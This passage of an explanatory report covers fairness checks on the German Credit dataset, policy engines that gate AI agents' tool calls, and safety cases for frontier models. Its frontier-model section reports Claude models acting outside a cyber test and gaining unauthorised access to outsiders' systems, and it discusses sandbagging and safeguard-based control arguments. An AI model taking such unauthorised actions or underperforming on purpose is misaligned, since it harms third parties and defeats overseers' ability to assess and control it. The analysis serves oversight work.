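| Data | Disparate impact by age | 0.286 | > 0.50 | Fail |
| Model | Accuracy | 0.795 | ≥ 0.70 | Pass |
| Model | Gap between the genders' predicted rates | 0.012 | < 0.10 | Pass |

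In "block" mode, the age failure would have stopped the run before training. Here the run continued, and the failure stayed on the repair list.

### What reweighting did

Before training the model, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues gave each record a weight to make credit outcomes independent of gender:

$$w_{g,y} = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Here *g* is the borrower's gender and *y* is the outcome. Under the usual labels, 310 of the borrowers are women, 109 of whom had bad credit. The weight for those 109 records is 0.31 × 0.30 / 0.109, or about 0.85, so each counts for slightly less than one record. The 191 men with bad credit get a weight of about 1.08. After weighting, 30% of each gender has bad credit, which makes the model less likely to score women as riskier.

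Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report that the gap between the genders then dropped to 0.012 while accuracy held at 0.795. They give neither figure for a model without reweighting, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also acknowledge that reweighting by gender did not address age, which they leave to a later round before the model goes on the market.

The small gap is also uncertain. Venturalítica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same example, tests the model on 200 records. About 62 of those would be women, so one changed prediction would move their rate by 1.6 percentage points. The margin of error on the gap would be roughly 12 points, more than the 10 points the control allows.

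### A gender check that compared two groups of men

The gender ratio in the table is 0.818, which passes. But the paper's text gives "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail.

Since 30% of all the loans in the dataset were bad, the rates of 35% and 28% must be rates of bad credit. They correspond to 109 of 310 women and 191 of 690 men. The rates of good credit are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, a ratio of 0.90. So neither published ratio compares women's rate of good credit with men's.

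The 0.818 comes from the column the software used for gender. In Venturalítica's *Column Binding*, "gender" maps to Attribute9, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes as "Personal status and sex". The column has four codes in use.

| Code | Usual label | Borrowers | With good credit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| A92 | Women, divorced, separated or married | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
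| A93 | Men, single | 548 | 402 | 73.4% |
| A94 | Men, married or widowed | 92 | 67 | 72.8% |

With more than two groups, a common method is to divide the lowest rate by the highest, as *Group Fairness Metrics* explains. That gives 60.0 / 73.4, or 0.818, which matches the published figure. The check was supposed to compare women with men, but it almost certainly compared divorced or separated men with single men.

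The labels are also unreliable, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that this version of the data has "severe errors in the coding information". The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019. Under her correction, code A92 covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the column. Code A93 now means married or widowed men. The 0.818 still compares two groups of men, but the "female" rate of 35.16% is now the rate for a mixed group of women and men.

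### Which outcome counts as positive?

The verdict also depends on which outcome the software counts as "positive". Using the original labels, the four possible calculations give these ratios:

| Groups compared | Positive means bad credit | Positive means good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.787 (fail) | 0.897 (pass) |
| All four codes | 0.666 (fail) | 0.818 (pass) |

Women and men differ by about 7.5 percentage points in both columns, but the ratio between their percentages changes because 7.5 points is a larger share of 35% than of 72%.

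Tools differ on which outcome they count as positive. A loan tutorial from Seldonian ML, a toolkit for training models under fairness constraints, counts a prediction of high risk as positive. IBM's *wxgov disparate impact metric* counts the favourable prediction, "no risk". Venturalítica's software accepts both "approved" and "default" as names for the outcome column, although they mean opposite things. A bank that marks defaults with a 1 and a bank that marks approvals with a 1 could therefore run the same policy and get ratios that mean different things.

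The Four-Fifths Rule compares how often each group is selected for something desirable, such as a job, so good credit is the closer match. By that measure, the comparison between women and men passes easily. But measuring good credit makes the test very lenient when defaults are rare. If 5% of men defaulted, women's default rate would have to exceed 24% before the ratio fell below 0.80.

A more basic problem with applying the rule here is that everyone in the dataset received a loan, and the outcome recorded is whether the loan turned out well. Venturalítica's *Level 1*, a tutorial for engineers, describes the gender control as a limit on favouritism in loan approvals, but with no refused applicants in the data, none of the four ratios can show whether the bank approved women less often than men.

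### Thresholds without reasons

The age check has a looser threshold than the gender check, and neither the paper nor the company's guides explain why. A borrower group with a ratio of 0.60 would pass the age check and fail the gender check. The new justification field is the obvious place for an explanation, but the policy files in Venturalítica's walkthrough leave that field out for all five controls.

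A looser threshold for age might be defensible. Older borrowers may have longer financial records, so a bank could have better reasons for treating borrowers differently by age than by gender. There may also be a technical reason. The tutorial says the control applies to "raw age", which suggests that every year of age is its own group. The dataset has about 50 ages, and some have only a few borrowers. If two of seven borrowers at one age had good credit and everyone at another age did, the ratio would be 2/7, or 0.286. Even if every borrower had the same 70% chance of good credit, a group of seven would have two or fewer borrowers with good credit about 3% of the time. With many small groups, at least one could easily have so few by chance.

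So the one failure in the run may be weak evidence of discrimination. The tutorial advises engineers never to lower a threshold to get a pass and to "fix the data" instead. The warning about thresholds is sensible, but the way the control divides people by age may need fixing first.

The accuracy threshold is too weak. A model that predicted good credit for everyone would be right 70% of the time on this dataset, exactly the minimum required. It would also treat men and women identically, so it would pass both controls on the model while being useless to a bank. SCI2S's *German Credit data set* suggests assigning a cost of 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to rejecting a good one. On that scale, accepting everyone costs 1,500 and rejecting everyone costs 700.

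Venturalítica's guides set different accuracy thresholds. The walkthrough requires 70%, but a sample policy in the *Policy Authoring Guide* requires 80%, which the model, at 79.5%, would fail.

The control on class sizes has a different fault. According to its description, the smaller class should make up at least 20% of the dataset, but the result of 0.429 is the size of the smaller class divided by that of the larger one (300/700). A dataset with 170 bad loans out of 1,000 would score 0.205 and pass, even though only 17% of its loans were bad.

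A written justification would have helped with most of these thresholds, but software can only check that the justification field isn't empty. The entry "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)" gives the source of the 0.80 threshold, but no reason why a US employment guideline should decide whether a European bank's training data are acceptable. Someone who knows European discrimination law would have to judge whether it should.

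### A legal reference to the wrong kind of system

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also ran the software on a medical model that identifies 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The run produced 37 rows of results, which shows that the software can handle a second kind of model. The paper gives none of the scores or verdicts, so readers cannot tell whether the model met its controls.

They classify the medical model as high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Those services include healthcare, which may explain the mistake, but a program that outlines organs on a scan doesn't decide who gets healthcare. It would normally be high-risk because it is part of a medical device, which Annex I covers. They correctly cite point 5(b) for credit scoring.

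The mistake would matter to a manufacturer because the requirements start to apply to Annex I products eight months later than to Annex III systems. The assessment procedure also differs, since providers of systems under point 5 generally assess their own compliance, while an outside body has to assess many medical devices. A link checker would accept the reference because point 5(a) exists, but a human reviewer would have a good chance of spotting the error if the text of the point were shown next to the reference.

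### Valid files, wrong contents

The results files passed validation against NIST's OSCAL schema. Validation checks the files' format but not which borrowers a ratio compares, so 0.818 would pass whether it compared women with men or two groups of men.

One more software check could have caught part of the problem. The paper reports the two groups' rates alongside the ratio, so a program could divide one rate by the other, get 0.787, and flag the mismatch with 0.818. It couldn't have determined which figure the compliance officer wanted, because none of the 16 new properties records which outcome is favourable or which groups to compare. Adding these two would be a simple improvement, and a minimum group size would help with the age check.

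Missing results are harder to notice because, according to the *Policy Authoring Guide*, the software silently skips a control if its inputs are missing, such as when a developer forgets to supply the model's predictions. If all the other controls passed, the report would show only passes. Venturalítica's *API Reference* describes a strict mode that raises an error instead. This mode turns on automatically in automated build systems but is off by default elsewhere, so an auditor should compare the list of results with the list of controls.

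Errors can also enter after the checks have finished. The software can use a language model to turn the results into the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. In Venturalítica's *60-Second Quickstart*, the sample documentation gives the age disparity as 0.36, but the run on the same page gave 0.286. The sample may be out of date, but a regulator who read only that document would have the wrong number.

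Still, the structured evidence lets a reader trace 0.818 to its source, because the controls name the measure and the threshold, the example code shows which column stands for gender, and the data are public. The claim "we tested the data for gender bias and found none" on a slide would have been just as wrong and much harder to refute. The recorded choices allow the kind of scrutiny that Paul and Nandy hope for in *Governance-as-Code*. But a real bank's customer records would be confidential, so only an auditor with access to them could repeat the calculation.

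### How much of this has been tried in real use?

The German Credit run is a demonstration on loans from half a century ago, and most related work is also at an early stage. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews methods for building requirements such as fairness and auditability into the software that trains, releases and monitors models. It covers 44 studies, selected from 2,590 records in six databases and supplemented from reference lists and recent conferences. Several had strong prototypes or controlled experiments, but fewer demonstrated long-term use in production. Nirujan and colleagues treat their grading of this evidence as a rough comparison because the studies describe their evaluations inconsistently.

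The choice of studies also depended on judgement. When two reviewers decided which full papers to include, their initial agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the disagreements by discussion, but another team could have chosen a noticeably different set.

Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, is one project in the review that does monitor AI in practice. It compares the output of imaging systems at multiple healthcare facilities with diagnoses that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. When the two disagree, facility staff can examine the case. The language model can also make mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't show whether it or the imaging system was wrong.

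Zampetti and colleagues examined 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers used simple tools for tracking experiments far more than tools for monitoring models after release. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged ordinary technical data and rarely kept fairness measures or results for separate groups, so an auditor would usually have no figures like the 35.16% and 27.68% to recalculate.

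## Deployment policies that software enforces on AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as a database or a payment system. The same agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task, so tests before release can't cover everything it might do. Logs record a mistake only after it has happened, but a policy engine can check each action just before the agent takes it.

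### A refund on its way to the payment system

Suppose a shop lets its customer service agent refund up to 500 dollars without approval. A customer wants 400 dollars back for a broken lamp.

1. The language model decides on a refund and produces a request with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount.
2. A gateway between the agent and its tools holds the request and passes it to the policy engine, along with the identity of the user.
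3. The engine compares the request with the shop's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or, in some systems, "ask a person".
4. The gateway records the decision and forwards the request to the payment system if the answer is "allow".

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a service that enforces policies on AI agents generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The policy engine sits outside the agent because nobody can guarantee in advance what a language model will do, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A company could put its limits in the model's instructions instead, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that instructions only make a violation less likely.

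Customers of the service write their rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for deciding who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a sample rule for a refund tool, which amounts to this:

```text
permit  process_refund
when    the user is "John"
and     amount < 500
```

The requirement printed above the rule allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule denies a refund of exactly $500. The same kind of boundary error was easy to make with day 90 in the 90-day release rule.

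Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". To involve a person, the shop's own software could send denied refunds to a manager.

### Three refunds of 400 dollars

Later that day the agent refunds another 400 dollars on the same order, and then another 400. The engine correctly allows all three refunds because each request is under the limit, and the customer receives 1,200 dollars in total. Cedar is designed without any memory of earlier requests, which keeps it fast and easy to analyse, so a rule can use only the current request and the data that comes with it.

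Another program could keep a list of earlier refunds and apply a rule to the total:

```python
def may_refund(amount, earlier_refunds):
    return sum(earlier_refunds) + amount <= 500
```

The rule allows the first refund but denies the second, which would bring the total to 800 dollars. Someone has to decide which earlier refunds count toward that total. A limit per order would stop this customer, while a lifetime limit per customer would also block a regular who returns two expensive coats in ten years.

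Kaptein and colleagues want every rule to be able to take such history into account. They give the general form as

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The 500-dollar limit is a special case that ignores *P* and Σ and always gives 0 or 1.

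Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other could leak information. Under one of the paper's sample rules, if an agent has opened a file with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5, any message it then tries to send outside the company scores 3/5, or 0.6. The engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, instead of rereading the whole history at every step.

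The shared record matters when agents break a rule together while each stays within its own permissions. For example, a bank may have to keep news of pending deals away from its traders. If an adviser's agent reads about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help, neither agent's own history shows the possible leak.

When several rules apply, the engine combines their scores:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

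If ten rules each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is about 0.65, so the engine might block an action that scores low under every rule. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so it counts one risk twice if two rules react to the same confidential file.

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses to ask a person or give the agent a hint. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule without enforcement first, to see what it would have blocked. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, though it describes a product from Kyvvu, with which all three authors are affiliated. The product's scores only indicate how serious a concern is. For a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of a violation, the scores would have to be calibrated against many records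 of agents' work in which people have marked the violations.

Other proposals also cover sequences of actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would check single actions as they pass between components and leave longer sequences to the program that coordinates the agents. *SARC* (2026) adds a queue for human approval that accounts for how long an action can still be undone. AWS has previewed dollar limits on what customers spend on models, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Such a limit also needs a running total, but of model costs rather than the agents' payments.

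### Policy Cards

An agent's rules are often scattered across contracts, risk registers and program code. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes putting all the rules that apply to one deployed agent into a single structured file with ten sections.

| Section | What it holds | Example for a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner and dates | Version 1.0.0 |
| `scope` | Where the card applies and whom it affects | Payments through the UK's Faster Payments system |
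| `applicable_policies` | The laws and internal policies behind the rules | Anti-money-laundering law |
| `controls` | Rules that allow, deny or escalate an action, and temporary exceptions | Deny a payment if a sanctions check finds a match |
| `obligations` | Things the agent must always do | Record the customer's consent |
| `monitoring` | What to log, how long to keep it, and which patterns to flag | Flag more than three payments in an hour |
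| `kpis_thresholds` | Targets, and failures that trigger a review | At most 1% of payment attempts break the rules |
| `change_management` | How to change or withdraw the card | Review the card after a critical failure |
| `assurance_mapping` | Matching parts of the AI Act and other frameworks | Annex IV of the Act, on technical documentation |
| `references` | Related documents | The model's documentation |

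Mavračić gives three rules from a sample card for banking. The first allows a payment of up to 2,000 pounds if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee isn't new, and the device and sanctions checks are clear. The second refers a payment to a person under conditions such as a risk score of 0.70 or more, a payment of at least 1,000 pounds to a new payee, or a customer location that doesn't match. The third denies payments with serious problems, such as a failed identity check.

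These rules leave gaps. Neither a low-risk payment of 500 pounds to a new payee nor one of 3,000 pounds to a known payee matches any of them. A payment whose only problem is the location matches both the first and the second, so the engine needs an order of priority. Mavračić presents the three as a selection, so other rules on the card may settle these cases. But the validator that comes with the format does not check for such gaps. It checks the card's form, for example that all ten sections are present, that the card doesn't expire before it starts, and that every rule ends in one of the three permitted outcomes.

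The pattern in the monitoring section is a simple rule about a sequence, but it would have missed the shop's refunds because there were only three payments and the rule requires more than three. The rule also counts payments without adding up the amounts.

Mavračić tested the format by writing cards for banking, medical triage and military planning, then running them through the validator. The paper does not measure whether agents with a card break fewer rules than agents without one. It also does not specify what applies the card, such as a gateway or the agent itself. If the agent applies it, the agent could skip the check. Kaptein and colleagues would call this voluntary compliance, and they argue that only enforced compliance gives a guarantee that others can verify.

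### Seven theorems about Cedar

A Cedar rule can express less than a Policy Card, but Cedar's developers can prove much more about it. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a compact model of the language in the theorem prover Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- If any "forbid" rule matches a request, the engine denies the request.
- If no "permit" rule matches, the engine denies the request.
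- If the engine allows a request, at least one "permit" rule matched.
- The order of the rules makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
- The engine's method of skipping irrelevant rules never changes a decision.
- A rule that passes Cedar's validator never fails because it meets the wrong type of data.
- Every calculation finishes.

The sixth property matters because the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on gift cards, but the rule misspells the name of the product-type field. The engine would skip the rule and might allow the refund, much as Open Policy Agent misses a violation when a field is absent. The validator catches the misspelling if someone runs it.

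These theorems describe the Lean model. The engine that handles real requests is a separate Rust program, about nine times as long, which the developers test but don't prove correct. Every day they run both versions on millions of randomly generated rules and requests and compare the answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar, including one in an outside package for reading internet addresses. In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues considered direct proofs about the Rust program impractical, but AI agents that write proofs may have changed that.

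### The request that gets two answers

When a company edits its rules, testing a few requests may miss an important one whose answer has changed. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language designed so that software can translate a set of rules into a logical formula. A solver can then compare two sets of rules by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies. The analyser displays any such request as a counterexample, and if none exists, the two sets are equivalent.

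For the refund rule, the shop could compare `amount < 500` with `amount <= 500`. If amounts are whole dollars, the two differ only for a refund of exactly 500 dollars, and the analyser would classify the second version as more permissive. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the other possible results are equivalent, less permissive and incomparable (each policy set allows something the other denies).

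Some changes are harder to judge by eye. In an example from AWS, a shop gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited edition. Someone then changes the exception to "unless they include a limited edition and the quantity is more than 200". The extra condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the condition looks stricter.

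*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) used Lean to prove five such analyses correct, assuming the solver is correct. A demonstration tool checked eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in three, such as a rule that has no effect because another already covers it.

### A correct engine with the wrong rule

The proofs show that the engine's design follows the rules as written, and the analyser shows what those rules allow. Neither shows whether the rules are what the company wanted, which matters more now that language models draft them. In AWS's service, an administrator can describe a rule in English and a model translates it into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools, that its conditions can all be true at once, and that it doesn't allow everything or deny everything.

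These checks catch real errors, such as a rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where its author probably meant "or". But the sample rule with the limit in the wrong place would pass them all, because it names a real tool, allows some refunds and denies others. So would a rule with a limit of 5,000 dollars instead of 500. The shop's manager could catch both errors by deciding what should happen to refunds of 499, 500, 501 and 5,000 dollars before seeing the engine's answers.

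The engine also must accept the facts in a request as given. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't change, but the model supplies the quantity. A false quantity might do little harm if the shop ships exactly what the request states. But if the shop allowed refunds only for damaged goods, the model would fill in the "damaged" field with whatever it had concluded from the customer's message.

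### "Do not give medical advice"

Some rules depend on what a message means. Mavračić's medical card denies the action `issue_diagnosis`, which works if the agent needs a separate tool to issue a diagnosis. If the agent writes "you have shingles" in a chat, the engine receives only text and has no `issue_diagnosis` action to deny.

IBM's Granite.Trust policy format is meant for rules of this kind. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, define each policy mainly by two lists in plain English, one of things a reply cannot contain and one of things it may contain. A ban on medical advice could look like this:

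```yaml
risk: medical_advice
short_reply_type: POLITE_REDIRECT
exception: MEDICAL_ADVICE_EXCEPTION
policy:
  reply_cannot_contain:
    - A diagnosis or a recommended dose for the user
  reply_may_contain:
    - General information about an illness
    - A suggestion to see a doctor
```

A second language model, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, judges whether the agent's reply breaks the policy. It has to classify ambiguous replies, such as "most adults with your symptoms take two tablets", which could count as general information or as a recommended dose.

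Lawyers can read this format more easily than a condition like `risk_score >= 0.70`. Baracaldo and colleagues tried it with two small groups. In the first, six people, including legal experts, reviewed 102 draft policies and reduced them to 80, mostly by merging duplicates. In the second, three legal experts wrote a new policy. They understood the format easily, although they copied the files into Word to edit them. Both groups largely ignored fields such as the reply type and the exception code, which Baracaldo and colleagues think software developers can fill in later. But the reply type determines whether a user gets a refusal or an answer with a disclaimer, so a lawyer would probably want to help choose it.

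AWS has combined the two kinds of rule. Since June 2026, its gateway has been able to use the results of model-based safety checks in policy decisions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The checks return severity and confidence scores, and customers set the thresholds (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a Cedar rule that uses such a score to block violent content. The theorems about Cedar still hold for this rule, but they cover only the comparison of the score with the threshold. An auditor can repeat that comparison from the log but can't tell from it whether the score was fair.

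### How often is the judge wrong?

Baracaldo and colleagues give no error rate for their judge. Datla and colleagues found that 5% of answers still broke a rule with their HIPAA filter in place, but they did not count the useful answers it blocked. General benchmarks for safety filters would not supply these missing figures either, because each company defines "medical advice" differently.

Even a good judge can produce many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 replies contain medical advice, and the judge blocks 95% of these and 2% of the harmless replies. Of the 293 replies it blocks, 198 would be harmless.

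| | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 replies with medical advice | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless replies | 198 | 9,702 |

Two-thirds of the blocked replies are harmless. The target in Mavračić's medical card is for clinicians to consider 90% of escalated cases justified, and this judge would reach only 32%. A company could raise the threshold to get closer to the target, but the judge would then miss more real violations, and the target doesn't count those misses.

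A company could estimate both kinds of error by asking doctors to label a random sample of replies, including replies that the judge let through. Test questions from IBM's own tools would be less reliable for this, because the tools use Granite Guardian to select them. If Granite Guardian fails to detect some kind of medical advice, the test may omit it too.

### What the records can show an auditor

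Limits on access are the easiest requirement to document. With Cedar, a company can prove that its rules never allow a refund above 500 dollars, whatever the request, whereas a log covers only the requests that agents have made. The proof applies only to requests that go through the gateway, so the auditor also needs evidence that the agent has no other connection to the payment system, which has to come from the company's network settings.

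A policy engine also produces much of the log that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems. A refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but its owner would want the same log. Kaptein and colleagues propose recording each proposed action, the steps before it, the version of the rules and the decision, so that an auditor can recalculate every decision. They suggest keeping the decisions widely available for audits but restricting access to the content of the messages, because the log contains the same customer data that the rules protect.

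The log can show who approved an action and when. If a manager approved 300 refunds in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, an auditor would have reason to doubt the review. But slower approvals wouldn't prove that the manager understood the requests. Kaptein and colleagues think that sending every action to a person would meet the letter of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, but defeat its purpose. They would ask for approval only for selected actions and show the reviewer the relevant history.

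The engine can also record which agent it was dealing with. A sample rule in the same paper compares a hash of the agent's instructions and tools with the hash from its registration, and stops the task if they differ. This rule would have caught the new tools that Heron, an invented model, received without a change in version number.

None of these records can show that 500 dollars was a sensible limit, that customers deserved their refunds, or that the remaining risk is acceptable, as Article 9 requires. For example, the log of an agent that gave 400 dollars to everyone who asked would show no violations. The log also shows little about what the model could do with more access than the shop gives it, which a safety case about the model should address.

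## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The shop's refund agent can reach only the tools behind its gateway. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is used by millions of people who give it tools and tasks its developer never planned for. Its safety case therefore has to cover what it could do when used by nearly anyone. Developers have started to publish arguments of this kind, and some researchers want software to keep these arguments up to date.

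### What companies have promised and what the law asks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set limits for severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. A safety case is one way for a company to show that it has kept this promise. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

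Anthropic's policy has become looser, though. Nathan Calvin complains that the third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin reads the policy correctly, an unconvincing safety argument no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. He also objects that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends both documents as necessary for flexibility.

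The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, companies must justify in a report on each model why its risks are acceptable, and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are much like defeaters, but the code doesn't require them in a form that software could monitor.

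California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and avoid materially misleading statements about such risks. It doesn't require them to show that the risk is acceptable, as a safety case would.

### The cyber template, from the top claim down

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out one such argument in detail, using Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. It is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do serious harm even without safeguards. Developers can also argue from control (safeguards prevent the harm) or trustworthiness (the model could do harm but consistently behaves well). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood.

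The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument divides attacks into novel and conventional. Testers can't list novel attacks in advance, so for these the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.

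Nobody can test that on a real power station, so testers use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. A program can grade these puzzles by checking whether the solver has the string. Suppose that apprentices solve 30% of the puzzles without AI, and non-experts using the invented model Heron solve 18%. Heron stays below the limit, so the claim about this risk model holds if the other premises do.

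With one risk model, one set of puzzles and one kind of test, the template rests on ten premises.

| Premise | Support in the template | Reason for doubt in the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer can deal with novel attacks | Monitoring, and plans to revise the case or withdraw the model | Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a model is costly |
| 2. The risk models include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
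| 3. The puzzles resemble real attacks | Experiments and expert opinion | Testers may prefer puzzles that the model fails |
| 4. The score limit matches real skill | Tests of people without the model | Volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation |
| 5. Nothing else about the puzzles matters | None (an assumption) | None listed |
| 6. The kind of test suits the risk model | Expert opinion | None listed |
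| 7. The score is below the limit | Test results and an independent review | None listed |
| 8. Testers got the best out of the model | Guidelines, public leaderboards, extra training on the task | Attackers may have better methods or data |
| 9. The model didn't underperform on purpose | Extra training on the task | The training may fail to bring out a hidden ability |
| 10. Nothing else held the score down | None (an assumption) | None listed |

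Software can check the seventh premise by comparing 18% with 30%. It can also confirm that every other premise has some support or is labeled as an assumption. Most of the remaining work is validation.

The second premise deserves more doubt than Goemans and colleagues give it in their template. They reason that a model that can't carry out the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This works for people, who usually learn easy skills first, but AI models often succeed at tasks people find hard while failing easier ones. A model could therefore fail the apprentice-level puzzles and still be good at a specialist step that an expert attacker needs.

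Goemans and colleagues chose not to define "unacceptable" numerically, because tying a puzzle score to, say, a one-in-a-million risk would suggest a precision that nobody has. They present the template as a proof of concept that doesn't guarantee safety. Buhl and colleagues similarly say that their shorter sketch of an inability case might be neither sufficient nor sound.

### Inability no longer works for cyberattacks

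The template dates from November 2024, before today's models. For the leading models, its central claim is now false or at least indefensible.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge and a working internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all of these tests, and an inability argument has to cover models in that condition.

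None of these tests measured how much a model helps a non-expert. But a model that can break into real systems by itself would almost certainly be of some use to a non-expert who asked it to do so. Other evidence supports this inference. In its June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

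Developers of such models now need a control argument. Anthropic's general-release models, for instance, have cyber safeguards. The top of the template can stay, but developers must replace the premises about puzzle scores with others, such as that the safeguards recognise disguised requests and that nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards. The second of these premises is false for a model that anyone can download.

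Inability arguments still make sense for weaker models and for other dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its misalignment argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities".

### Ten premises at 95% each

Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as simply true or false and suggest adding probabilities later. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, offers a fuller way to assess confidence. It keeps Rushby's requirement that the reasoning between claims be strictly deductive. Safety case writers record doubts about the argument, called defeaters, inside the case and either answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. They should stop only when they can think of no credible doubt that would change the decision.

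In this method, evidence has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. Suppose a harmless model would score below the limit 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would do so 40% of the time because the testers used poor prompts. Starting from even odds, a low score makes it 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%, likely that the model is harmless. If better prompting cut the 40% to 5%, the same low score would make it 95% likely, and the eighth premise in the table would be much stronger.

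Now suppose that the developer is 95% confident in each of the ten premises. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If they aren't independent, the answer could be higher or lower. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed ten times 5%:

$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

Confidence in the whole set is lowest when no two premises ever fail together, and reaches its maximum of 95% when they all fail together or not at all. To guarantee 95% for the whole set regardless of how the premises depend on one another, the developer would need 99.5% confidence in each premise.

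In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, although the attempt improved the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. Researchers can repeat this procedure exactly, but similar models may share blind spots. The paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

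There are good objections to the whole calculation. The 95% is usually somebody's impression, and multiplying ten impressions doesn't make the result more reliable. The total also depends on how the author divides up the argument. Someone who merged the ten premises into five and felt 95% sure of each would get 77% without learning anything about the model. Leaving a premise out has the same effect on the total as being certain of it. Finally, 60% is the chance that all the premises hold, which is different from the chance that the model is safe. Heron could be harmless even if the puzzles were badly chosen.

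Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They advised against relying on such methods until somebody validates them. The arithmetic is still useful as a warning to readers, who tend to overestimate a conclusion when they see ten solid-looking premises, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to release a model.

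### Claims that reopen themselves

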